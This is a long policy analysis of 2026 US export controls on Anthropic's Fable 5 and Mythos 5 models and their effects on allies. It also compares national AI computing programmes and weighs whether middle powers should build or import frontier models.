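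A more basic problem, laid out in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that the customer doesn't receive the model. American law treats sending a controlled item abroad as an export, and releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's trained parameters or source code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and in 2016 it explained that merely potential access to technology was not a release.

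The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this, so the security concern is real. The legal argument is weaker, because the rules on deemed exports exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can, with a lot of effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

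Members of Congress and at least one customer challenged the order. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked the department for its evidence, and whether it had carried out the consultation that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order overturned. Lutnick withdrew it a week later. A lawsuit is too slow to help a foreign customer in an 18-day cut-off, and the department's letter threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it didn't comply.

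### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, when he withdrew the controls on both models.

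Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign users. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to international partners, although the law no longer required a licence.

Anthropic made concessions. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and a share of its computing power for testing and research.

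These promises go further than an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order on Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government therefore withdrew the ban without giving up its claim to the power to impose it.

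### Controlling a chip and controlling a model

Export controls on chips block only future sales. Chips that a customer already owns keep working, so the shortage may take years to hurt, and a country that has fallen behind may need years to recover after the policy changes. A hosted model runs in a data centre operated by the developer or a cloud company, so customers lose access as soon as the operator stops serving them. Lutnick needed only a letter to one company to cut off foreign users, and Fable 5 was back a day after he withdrew the controls.

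*The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work where there are physical chokepoints and inspectors can track equipment by serial number. To enforce the June order, however, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality. An internet address may show that a Canadian user is in Ohio, but it doesn't show her nationality.

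Business customers make the problem much harder. They build models into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, which send requests without anyone logging in to Anthropic's website. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that they might have to trace all these connections and work out whether a foreign employee or contractor was using any of them.

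This difficulty gave foreigners some accidental protection in June, because Anthropic couldn't cut them off without cutting off Americans too. Americans who wanted their own access back campaigned against the restrictions, and foreign users benefited. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had asked the government to lift the restrictions.

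The list of 26 June approved whole organisations, including their foreign staff, so nobody had to check passports. If developers verify their business customers in advance, a future order could cut off foreign organisations and leave American ones online. This would harm the United States much less and provoke less opposition at home, so a threat to do it would be more credible.

None of this would work on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

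### What other governments said and did

The European Commission's first response was mild. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

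The Commission then raised the matter with the White House, since Anthropic couldn't legally restore access on its own. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that only days before the order, Anthropic had been negotiating to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September.

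Britain asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* repeats a *Telegraph* report in which an anonymous source said there was "zero chance" of one. American officials indicated they were more likely to relax the rules for everyone, as they eventually did for Fable 5. The refusal is striking because Britain had helped to test the models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a copy of a House of Lords debate, records a minister saying on 16 June that the AI Security Institute had examined both before their release.

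Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) that "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", but that countries would be doing something wrong if they didn't learn from it and diversify. He compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, in which many banks had relied on similar models of risk.

The order made no exception for members of Pax Silica, so people in India, Japan and South Korea had no more right to use the two models than people in China.

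It is easy to credit the order with more policy than it caused. The main programmes that governments could point to in response were already under way:

| Government | Programme | Start |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Five teams building national foundation models | 2025 |
| Britain | £500 million Sovereign AI Fund | April 2026 |
| EU | Tech Sovereignty Package on chips, cloud services, open-source software and energy | 3 June 2026 |
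| Canada | "AI for All", a $2.3 billion strategy that includes a national supercomputer | 4 June 2026 |

The Lords minister also cited Britain's AI hardware plan, which the government could not have designed in the four days since the order. Canada's strategy already described dependence on foreign cloud providers as a weakness, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The order gave these governments a better argument for what they were already doing. French leaders, for example, used it to call for faster support for Mistral, France's leading model developer.

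Nor did every government respond by moving away from the United States. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration that same month.

Britain's access to models for testing did get worse. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without submitting it to the AI Security Institute, though it gave access to similar American organisations. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute said in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that any British AI strategy relying on the AI Security Institute for more than two years "is unserious".

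### A brief cut-off as evidence of dependence

The June 2026 order showed that the United States could cut off allied countries. American officials took a model away from their closest allies in one evening, without warning, on legal grounds that specialists doubt. Until then, a minister could dismiss such a cut-off as a scenario for think tanks. *Europe 2031* had placed one in 2029.

The damage was modest, partly because the models were only three days old. Few customers can have reorganised their work around them, and most could go back to what they had used the week before. In the earlier leverage example, losing a model worth $10 billion a year would cost about $0.5 billion over 18 days, compared with $30 billion over three years. Cybersecurity was an exception, because no equal substitute for Mythos 5 existed for that work. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s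 Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that defenders in partner countries lost access too.

The episode is also poor evidence that the United States uses AI to coerce its allies, because the reported contents of the letter include no demand on a foreign government. Allies were affected by a dispute between an American company and American officials. That is less sinister than blackmail, but in one respect it is harder to guard against. The Dutch can deter deliberate pressure by hinting at what they might do with ASML's machines, but the hint won't deter an official who isn't thinking about the Netherlands.

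Carney's advice to diversify works well against an order aimed at one company. In June, a customer could have switched to GPT-5.5. Diversifying works less well if all the suppliers are American, as the limits on GPT-5.6 showed two weeks later. To be safe from US government restrictions in general, and not only from its disputes with a particular company, a customer needs a supplier under another country's law or a model on machines the customer controls.

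How much to spend on that depends on which services are at risk. In *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, calls the June order the "kill switch" made real, but thinks a large or lasting suspension of ordinary services such as office software and cloud hosting is unlikely. That seems right, since cutting off office software would destroy a huge, established American export business for little gain in security. The newest models are a more likely target because officials worry about how they could be misused, and these models are also the hardest to replace. European experts agreed that the order was a wake-up call but not on how to respond, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

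## National computing programmes: what they buy and what they leave dependent

Governments pay for AI computers partly so that they can keep running models if a foreign supplier cuts off access. They also want affordable computing for universities and start-ups, and a place to process health records or defence data under their own law.

How much a programme helps depends on who pays, who supplies the chips, who owns the machines, who gets to use them, and which country's law binds the operator. Chatham House notes that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the US to hand over data they store abroad. American investigators may therefore be able to obtain a Frankfurt hospital's records if an American company runs the data centre that holds them.

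States pay for computing in two main ways. A public body can buy a computer and have a university run it. The state decides who uses the machine, but it bears the whole cost and has to replace the machine when it ages. Alternatively, a company can build and own the computer while the state signs an offtake agreement, a promise to buy some of the machine's time for several years. This costs the state much less and helps the company borrow, but other customers get most of the machine's time.

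### Five programmes compared

All five programmes below rely mainly on American chip designs. They differ more in who runs the machines.

| Programme | Who pays | Who runs the machines | Whose law binds the operator | Who gets time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Research Resource | The state | Universities | British | Researchers, start-ups, government bodies |
| EU gigafactories | Private consortia, with public bodies buying time | An operator based in the EU | EU and national, with an exemption for large cloud customers | Commercial customers, and public users on the time that the state buys |
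| Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | The state and private investors | Public bodies and companies | Canadian, plus foreign law for foreign companies | Researchers and companies |
| South Korea's processor purchases | The state and companies | Mostly domestic cloud providers | South Korean | Domestic model developers and other users |
| Gulf campuses | State funds and foreign partners | Local and American companies | Local and American | American AI companies, governments, local firms |

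Britain already has a small amount of working capacity. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,400 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which each combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator similar to an H100. Hazell, who works for the centre that runs the machine, describes the programme in *UK Sovereign AI* (2026). In June 2026 Cambridge launched a second computer, Zenith, which Dell built with AMD for £36 million of public money.

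The British government has promised £750 million for a larger AI supercomputer that should start work in 2030. It has set aside £400 million of that for specialised chips, including a £150 million commitment to buy chips for running trained models. British start-ups such as Fractile and Olix could supply those chips.

A four-year wait could leave a computer far too small to train the best AI models. Liz Kendall wrote in *24 Months*, while she was technology secretary, that the compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year for over a decade. If it kept growing fourfold a year, training the best model of 2030 would take 256 times as much compute as training the best model of 2026.

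The £500 million Sovereign AI Fund is a separate programme that mostly buys shares. It typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a British AI company and can add up to a million chip-hours on the public computers, which is less than eight days of Isambard-AI's total capacity (5,400 chips × 24 hours = 129,600 chip-hours a day). By July 2026 the fund had bought stakes in four companies, Isomorphic Labs, Ineffable Intelligence, the materials company CuspAI, and Callosum, which works on combining different kinds of chips. The government has since promised it another £140 million. Kendall expected some of the investments to fail and said the government would back the team anyway. It would be more awkward if a company succeeded and its founders sold it to a foreign buyer. A small shareholding wouldn't prevent that, so ministers would still have to use their takeover powers.

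The EU also has working machines. Its 19 AI factories are centres attached to public supercomputers, where researchers and companies can get computing time and help. The most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, came fifth in the November 2026 TOP500 world ranking, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC JU is the body through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers. The ranking overstates how public machines compare with private ones, because it tests scientific calculation and companies seldom enter their AI clusters. Another computer of JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque, is due in France in 2027.

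The gigafactories are meant to be several times larger, and none exists yet. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced them in February 2025. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations* lists 76 expressions of interest that year, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. The Czech newspaper e15 reports in *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* that the call for bids came out only in July 2026, more than six months late and with half the public money originally planned.

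Bidders for the EU's AI gigafactories originally had until 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that no bids had arrived, though bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. EuroHPC JU then moved the deadline for medium-sized sites to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It has extended the deadline for large sites twice, most recently to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

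Canada's programme combines the two ways of paying. The government set aside C$2 billion in 2024, with up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to support commercial data centres and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. Chatham House describes the strategy as a direct response to high costs and limited domestic capacity. The national supercomputer in Canada's June 2026 strategy has only been announced, so for now the programme mainly makes existing computing cheaper for Canadian users.

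South Korea chose the simplest method, buying processors directly. Its government committed to obtaining 10,000 within a year so that its national AI computing centre could open early. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost about $300 million. *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints*, a column by the telecoms analyst Nandlall, puts the wider public-private programme at more than 250,000 processors. Nandlall thinks direct purchases suit AI better than grants because hardware can be out of date by the time a grant programme delivers it. The European delays support this view, though a commitment to buy chips does not by itself produce a working data centre.

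The Gulf states use their money and cheap energy to attract American companies. OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are due to operate the planned one-gigawatt Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain is investing in Arabic models to reduce dependence on the United States and China. Chatham House notes that China's Huawei Cloud supports the Saudi government's own cloud services, so the kingdom has to manage its dependence on both countries.

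### The arithmetic of one gigafactory

The EU plans up to four medium-sized gigafactories and three large ones. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets the minimum for a large site at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, about four times JUPITER's capacity. The H100 is only a unit of measurement here. A large site might therefore need fewer than the 100,000 cutting-edge chips that Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, since 50,000 would be enough if each did the work of two H100s.

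The tender gives no price for the chips. At an assumed €25,000 per H100-equivalent, they would cost:

100,000 × €25,000 = €2.5 billion

Newer chips usually do more work per euro, so the real figure could be lower. If storage, networking, rack cooling and other computing equipment cost another €1 billion, the total for computing equipment comes to €3.5 billion. EuroHPC JU estimates that a whole site will cost at least €4–5 billion, which leaves roughly €1 billion for the building, the grid connection and everything else.

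The EU will pay at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the countries taking part have to at least match its contribution:

EU share: 17% × €3.5 billion = €595 million

EU and national money together: €1.19 billion

That is about 26% of a €4.5 billion site. Officials describe the public share as about a third, which is true only of the computing equipment. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, a Bulgarian summary of another outlet's reporting, understates what public money covers by saying it pays only for the AI chips. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, which predates the tender, also includes memory, storage, networking, racks and software in the eligible equipment. The consortium must pay for the building, staff and electricity itself.

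The EU advertises a maximum contribution of €1 billion for a large site, but it limits its contribution to 17% of the cost of computing equipment. A consortium could get the full €1 billion only if its equipment cost about €5.9 billion, which is more than EuroHPC JU's estimate for an entire site. Likewise, the EU could spend its full €5 billion only if the seven sites needed €29.4 billion of computing equipment. That is nearly all of the €30 billion in public and private investment that the Commission expects, so the buildings would need additional funding.

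Much of the public money is also uncertain. Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion comes from its current budget, and the rest depends on a budget for 2028 onwards that governments haven't agreed. A large site can count on €200 million from the EU and €200 million from national governments, which together cover about 9% of its cost. In return, it has to install 40,000 H100-equivalents within 18 months of signing the contract. It would expand to 100,000 later if there is money for it.

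Under the offtake agreement, even the committed public payments start only when the site opens. They then run for five years, at €80 million a year for a large site. The consortium therefore has to finance the construction itself and hope that other customers will buy the remaining capacity.

National pledges are a further constraint. The EU needs €5 billion in matching money to spend its own maximum. In July 2026, 18 of its 27 governments pledged a total of about €3 billion, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, a Romanian report based on Politico's. The usable amount may be well under €3 billion, because governments whose countries don't win a gigafactory site don't have to pay. The Dutch government declined to pledge, saying its budget had no room. It preferred to develop AI infrastructure flexibly rather than reserve a large sum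 in advance.

The consortia will also need a great deal of electricity. A large site must eventually support 150 megawatts of computing equipment. If it used that much all year, it would consume:

150 MW × 8,760 hours = 1.3 million megawatt-hours

Electricity for the example site would cost about €130 million a year at full power, assuming a price of €100 per megawatt-hour. Nandlall says industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States, so electricity for an identical American site would cost about €65 million. Over five years the difference would be about €330 million, more than half of the €595 million the EU would contribute to the site. A data centre never runs at full power all the time, so the real gap would be somewhat smaller, but still a large part of the subsidy.

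### The gigafactories beside American data centres

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to a count in Tom's Hardware (2026) after their first-quarter results. That is almost $2 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of a €4.5 billion gigafactory (about $5.2 billion at $1.15 to the euro) in less than three days, and of the whole €30 billion programme in under three weeks.

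The comparison is a little unfair to Europe because the American total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, and some of that money goes into data centres in Europe. But the European programme would spread its €30 billion over several years.

Electrical power is a better basis for comparing individual sites. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's American company xAI, as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. That is more than six times the 150-megawatt minimum for a large gigafactory. The EU's whole programme of seven gigafactories, if all were built at their minimum size, would total 930 megawatts (4 × 120 + 3 × 150), roughly the same as Colossus 2 alone.

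The programme's seven sites would still more than double the EU's AI compute, Stan reports. At their minimum sizes, they would add 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5% of the world total that Stanford HAI estimated in its 2026 report. But that total has been more than tripling every year. Two more years of growth at that rate would reduce the share to about 0.3%, and the full sites are unlikely to open before 2029.

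The EU's plans are modest next to South Korea's. Only 220,000 of the EU's planned 600,000 H100-equivalents have firm public funding. South Korea has about a ninth of the EU's population, and its wider programme is for more than 250,000 processors, many of them probably newer than the H100.

### What remains foreign

None of these programmes removes the dependence on American chip designs and Taiwanese factories. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help gigafactory consortia get hardware, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Those letters don't bind the US government, whose export rules still determine whether the companies can ship the chips to Europe.

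Buying the chips once doesn't end the dependence. The EU's offtake payments last five years because owners usually write off this kind of hardware over that period. A site that replaced €2.5 billion of chips every five years would spend about €500 million a year just to stay the same size. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to include European chips in the expansion phase but doesn't require it. A strict requirement would probably leave the sites with worse machines, since Europe has no equivalent of Nvidia.

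Software is the next dependence, and the EU is more demanding about it. Bidders have to plan to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software in use by the fourth year after a site opens. For a site that is contracted in early 2027 and takes the full 18 months to open, that deadline falls in 2032, about a year before the first public payments end. Until then the site can use foreign software, and by the deadline its customers may have built their own systems around the foreign tools and have little wish to change.

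Foreign cloud companies are a harder problem because a gigafactory may need them as customers. The EU requires the consortium's lead company to be under European control and staff based in the EU to run the machines. But large customers such as American cloud companies may manage their own part of a gigafactory and sell services from it without meeting all of the gigafactory's sovereignty conditions, although the people who use that part are still screened. If a French company rented a model from an American provider inside a European gigafactory, its data could therefore be subject to the CLOUD Act, and it could lose the model under another order like the one in June 2026.

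KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, asked EuroHPC JU to reject consortia in which non-European cloud companies have a dominant or controlling position. Its members would benefit from having fewer American competitors, but it points to a real conflict. A site may struggle to pay its debts without big foreign customers, but may do little for European independence if it has too many of them.

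The doubts about demand explain why EuroHPC JU allows the exemption. According to Fakti, unnamed industry experts think very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but is still wary of the economics. Other telecoms companies are more willing, including Telefónica in Spain, Orange and Iliad in France, and Telia, which wants to spread a gigafactory across Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia.

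Some of these projects might go ahead without EU support. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace is already building a data centre near Prague and intends to open it even if its bid fails, e15 reports. If a project would be built anyway, public money would buy computing time and some influence over the site, but it would add much less capacity than the official figures suggest.

Energy is the dependence a country can do most to reduce on its own. Chatham House argues that energy may give middle powers more leverage than anything else AI needs. France has used its nuclear power in this way. Nandlall describes how it attracted €109 billion of promised AI investment in 2025 by offering land and reliable electricity, with almost no money from its treasury. But much of that capital is foreign, and so are the chips. Britain is in a weaker position, since its government considers grid connections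 the biggest obstacle to its AI Growth Zones, where data centres get faster planning approval.

Nandlall harshly criticises countries that buy foreign chips, models and software while "labeling the invoice sovereignty". The criticism fits the Gulf campuses, where American companies control much of what happens in the buildings. It is less fair to Isambard-AI, because a British university owns the Nvidia chips and decides what runs on them. If its suppliers stopped providing spare parts and software updates, the machine would deteriorate only slowly.

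### Research, public services and bargaining power

Defenders of these programmes mostly accept that their countries can't match the United States. Kanishka Narayan, then Britain's minister for AI and online safety, said in June 2026 that a country is sovereign if it has enough leverage to make its own choices about the technologies that matter, even if it doesn't own every layer of the stack. Chatham House similarly argues that data centres bring partial gains in sovereignty even when foreign firms build them or supply the parts.

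Research is the easiest benefit to demonstrate. A company called Prima Mente is using Isambard-AI to build biological models for studying Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. Another, Doubleword, runs AI models on it for 90–95% less than other leading providers charge, according to Hazell. That discount reflects the subsidy more than efficiency, because taxpayers have already paid for the chips. But a public machine is meant to lower costs for researchers and young companies, and most universities couldn't afford commercial rates for a large project.

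The AI Security Institute has also used Isambard-AI for a joint study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model by tampering with its training data. Because Britain owes much of its influence on AI safety to the AI Security Institute, supporting this research may be the country's most valuable use of the machine. A few thousand chips can support good safety research, but they are far too few to compete with an American laboratory.

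Public services such as tax offices and hospitals need computing capacity mostly to run trained models, which must work every day. Nandlall thinks most of the economic value and nearly all the legal risk lie in running models, yet governments spend most of their money on capacity for training them. The EU has partly avoided this mistake. In its first contracts with the large gigafactories, 40% of the computing time it buys will go to ready-made AI services that public bodies and small companies can use without their own specialists.

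The bargaining argument depends on how quickly a government could move essential services onto computers in its own country in an emergency. Moving them onto Isambard-AI would be fairly simple, because the state paid for the machine and could tell researchers to wait. But it has only 5,400 chips, so ministers would have to choose which services came first.

A gigafactory would have far more capacity, but a smaller share of it would be available to the government. If public money bought a third of a large site's time, that would equal about 33,000 H100s, well above JUPITER's total. But the consortium has to give public authorities priority for exceptionally heavy work only "on a best-efforts basis". Its commercial customers will also have contracts, and in a cut-off they would want the machines at the same time. A firm right to take over part of the site in an emergency would make the public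 money much more useful as insurance. It would also make the remaining time less reliable for commercial customers and so harder to sell, and the consortia are already worried about finding enough buyers.

The modest defence also doesn't quite fit how the EU presents the gigafactories. Officials promise infrastructure for developing frontier AI in Europe, a much more ambitious aim than helping researchers and hospitals. Several more machines like JUPITER might be enough for the smaller aim, and governments could add them one at a time as demand grew. The Dutch government said it wanted something close to this when it declined to pay.

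## Whether countries outside the United States and China can build their own models

Only the United States and China have built AI models at the frontier, though several other countries have built general-purpose models. A model that lags behind the best can still be good enough for a tax office, and it gives a government a fallback in a dispute. Reaching the frontier would cost far more, and people disagree about whether any group of countries could do it or should try.

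### What national projects have produced

The French company Mistral has come closest. It offered customers a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released it as an open-weight model on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 52 billion of them at each step. It contains 128 specialised parts, or "experts", and sends each piece of text through four of them, plus one that is always active. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the machine has to keep every expert in memory.

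At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 chip has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least six chips, and more in practice because the machine also has to store the text the model is processing. A server with eight B200s costs very roughly half a million dollars, which a ministry or a large hospital group could afford. The licence lets them run and adapt the model, but a cloud company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to sell access to it.

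Mistral designed the model for long, complex tasks, with an emphasis on defence against cyberattacks. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said some customers couldn't get enough access to closed models to defend themselves, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. In early results, the model trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two Chinese open-weight models on a programming test, but scored three times as high as GPT-6 Astra on a test of legal work. Those results came from Mistral, which had an interest in choosing tests that favoured its model.

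t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026) reports that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia accelerators. At an assumed $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $150 million. The company's total costs are much higher, since it also pays for staff, electricity and experiments that fail. In September it raised €3 billion from investors led by South Korea's Samsung Electronics.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a widely used index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Mistral Large 4 scores 26 at its strongest setting, a big improvement on the 5 scored by Mistral's Medium 3.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Mistral acknowledges that Chinese open-weight models score higher. The leading American model scored 60 in June, but that was on an older version of the index with different tests, so the scores aren't directly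 comparable.

The index is also mostly in English, although a common reason for building a national model is to have one that works well in the country's own language. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company tests other languages separately, so a model could be excellent at Swiss German or Korean without gaining a point.

Switzerland has built its own model, Apertus. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from more than 1,000 languages. They wanted researchers and public bodies to be able to examine the model fully, so they published the training data and methods as well as the parameters. On general-knowledge tests, the larger version did about as well as Meta's Llama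 3.1, which was already a year old.

A standard approximation gives an idea of the cost. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the final training run would take roughly 4.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $9 million. A small, rich country can easily afford this, but by 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*. (CFG is the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.)

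Abu Dhabi's Institute of Foundation Models followed a similar approach with K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model released in December 2025. K2-V2 scores 89 on a separate measure of openness in Artificial Analysis' *All indexes*, the same as a model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit known for publishing everything. Openness helps other researchers, but the score doesn't measure the model's ability.

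South Korea has the more ambitious aim of building models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. Its government budgeted about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million) for a contest among five teams, which began in 2025. In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated two of the teams. The largest remaining entry, from SK Telecom, had 519 billion parameters. One of the eliminated teams was led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba to process images. The ministry decided that Naver's model wasn't independent enough. This strict rule makes sense if the aim is to learn how to build every part of a model. It makes less sense as protection against a cut-off, because Alibaba couldn't take back a component that Naver had already downloaded.

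### The case for importing frontier AI

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers need frontier AI but can't build it, so they should concentrate on securing imports. He thinks merely good AI will often be inadequate, because its value depends on what competitors and enemies have. A company with a weaker model may lose business to rivals with a better one. A government may be overwhelmed by AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings, and its cyber defences may fail against attackers who have stolen a leading model.

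Middle powers lack most of what frontier developers need, including capital, energy, chips and talent. They also lack a large software business whose revenue could pay for the next model. Even their most ambitious projects would only match the computing capacity the United States had a year earlier. Leicht thinks a new method is unlikely to make huge data centres unnecessary, though many hope for one. Searching for one also takes a lot of compute, and whoever finds it will probably need even more to exploit it.

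That leaves *fast-following*, which means copying the leaders' successful methods a few months later at lower cost. Leicht doubts that this can last if the leaders earn most of the revenue. According to CFG, the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on a model and a follower can produce something similar for 5% of that, or $50 million. At that growth rate, three years later the leader would be spending about $43 billion and the follower $2.1 billion. A government that could easily spend $50 million might not be willing to spend $2.1 billion.

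Leicht worries most that such a company would fail slowly. Whenever a minister wondered whether the country needed a better plan, the company could report progress and ask for another year. The government might also force hospitals and businesses to buy the inferior product to keep the company alive. Leicht would give national developers only limited support, and only as long as it didn't make imports harder.

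His alternative is "compute for access", in which governments negotiate long-term framework agreements with foreign developers, tied to investment in data centres. The agreements would guarantee services for the state and set terms for private customers. They would have to deal with three risks:

- **Higher prices or worse service.** A country can protect itself by using software that lets it change models easily.
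- **Rationing.** A supplier short of computing power may give priority to its own training runs or to customers at home. Buying from data centres in several countries helps.
- **A complete cut-off.** No contract can rule this out, so the country needs secure machines for its most sensitive work and a weaker model in a friendly country to fall back on. Leicht suggests that European allies could jointly keep Mistral going for this purpose.

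The objection is convincing about frontier models, but less convincing about how many users need them. Leicht cites high-frequency trading as a market where tiny advantages matter, but that market is unusual. A town council that uses last year's model to answer letters, for example, isn't competing with anyone. Leicht acknowledges that not every use will need the best AI, but he thinks going without it is too risky for a country.

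He also called a cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporter's credibility for a long time. The June 2026 order suggests that a short cut-off does much less damage, since the EU joined an American supply-chain initiative the same month. Leicht co-wrote a report on how the United States could promote AI sales to its allies, and he discloses this professional interest in exports at the start of the essay.

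Others have made similar arguments for years. In TIME's *Why Europe's Efforts to Gain AI Autonomy Might Be Too Little* (2024), Robert Trager of Oxford's Martin School suggested that many countries would do better to train models on cloud systems abroad. In return, he wanted them to get a say in international governance, which is a much bigger concession than reliable service.

### What a joint frontier project would take

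In *The Moonshot*, which he wrote days after the June 2026 order, Leicht took the opposite possibility seriously. If frontier AI is decisive and the United States can't be relied on to share it, he argues, other democracies would need a frontier developer of their own whatever the price. He estimates the price at $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and secure data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
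| Compensation to reduce political opposition, such as energy subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying up existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

These are rough guesses, as Leicht says, and some are inconsistent. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but 150 people on $5–8 million a year would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. This error hardly affects the total, which depends mainly on the price of chips. The project would need nearly 800 times as many accelerators as Mistral used for Large 4.

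Money is less of an obstacle than it looks. Leicht's likely founding members are the EU, Canada and Australia, and spending $125 billion a year would take about 0.5% of their combined annual output of about $25 trillion. He would keep membership open to Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would risk their security relationships with the United States by joining at the start.

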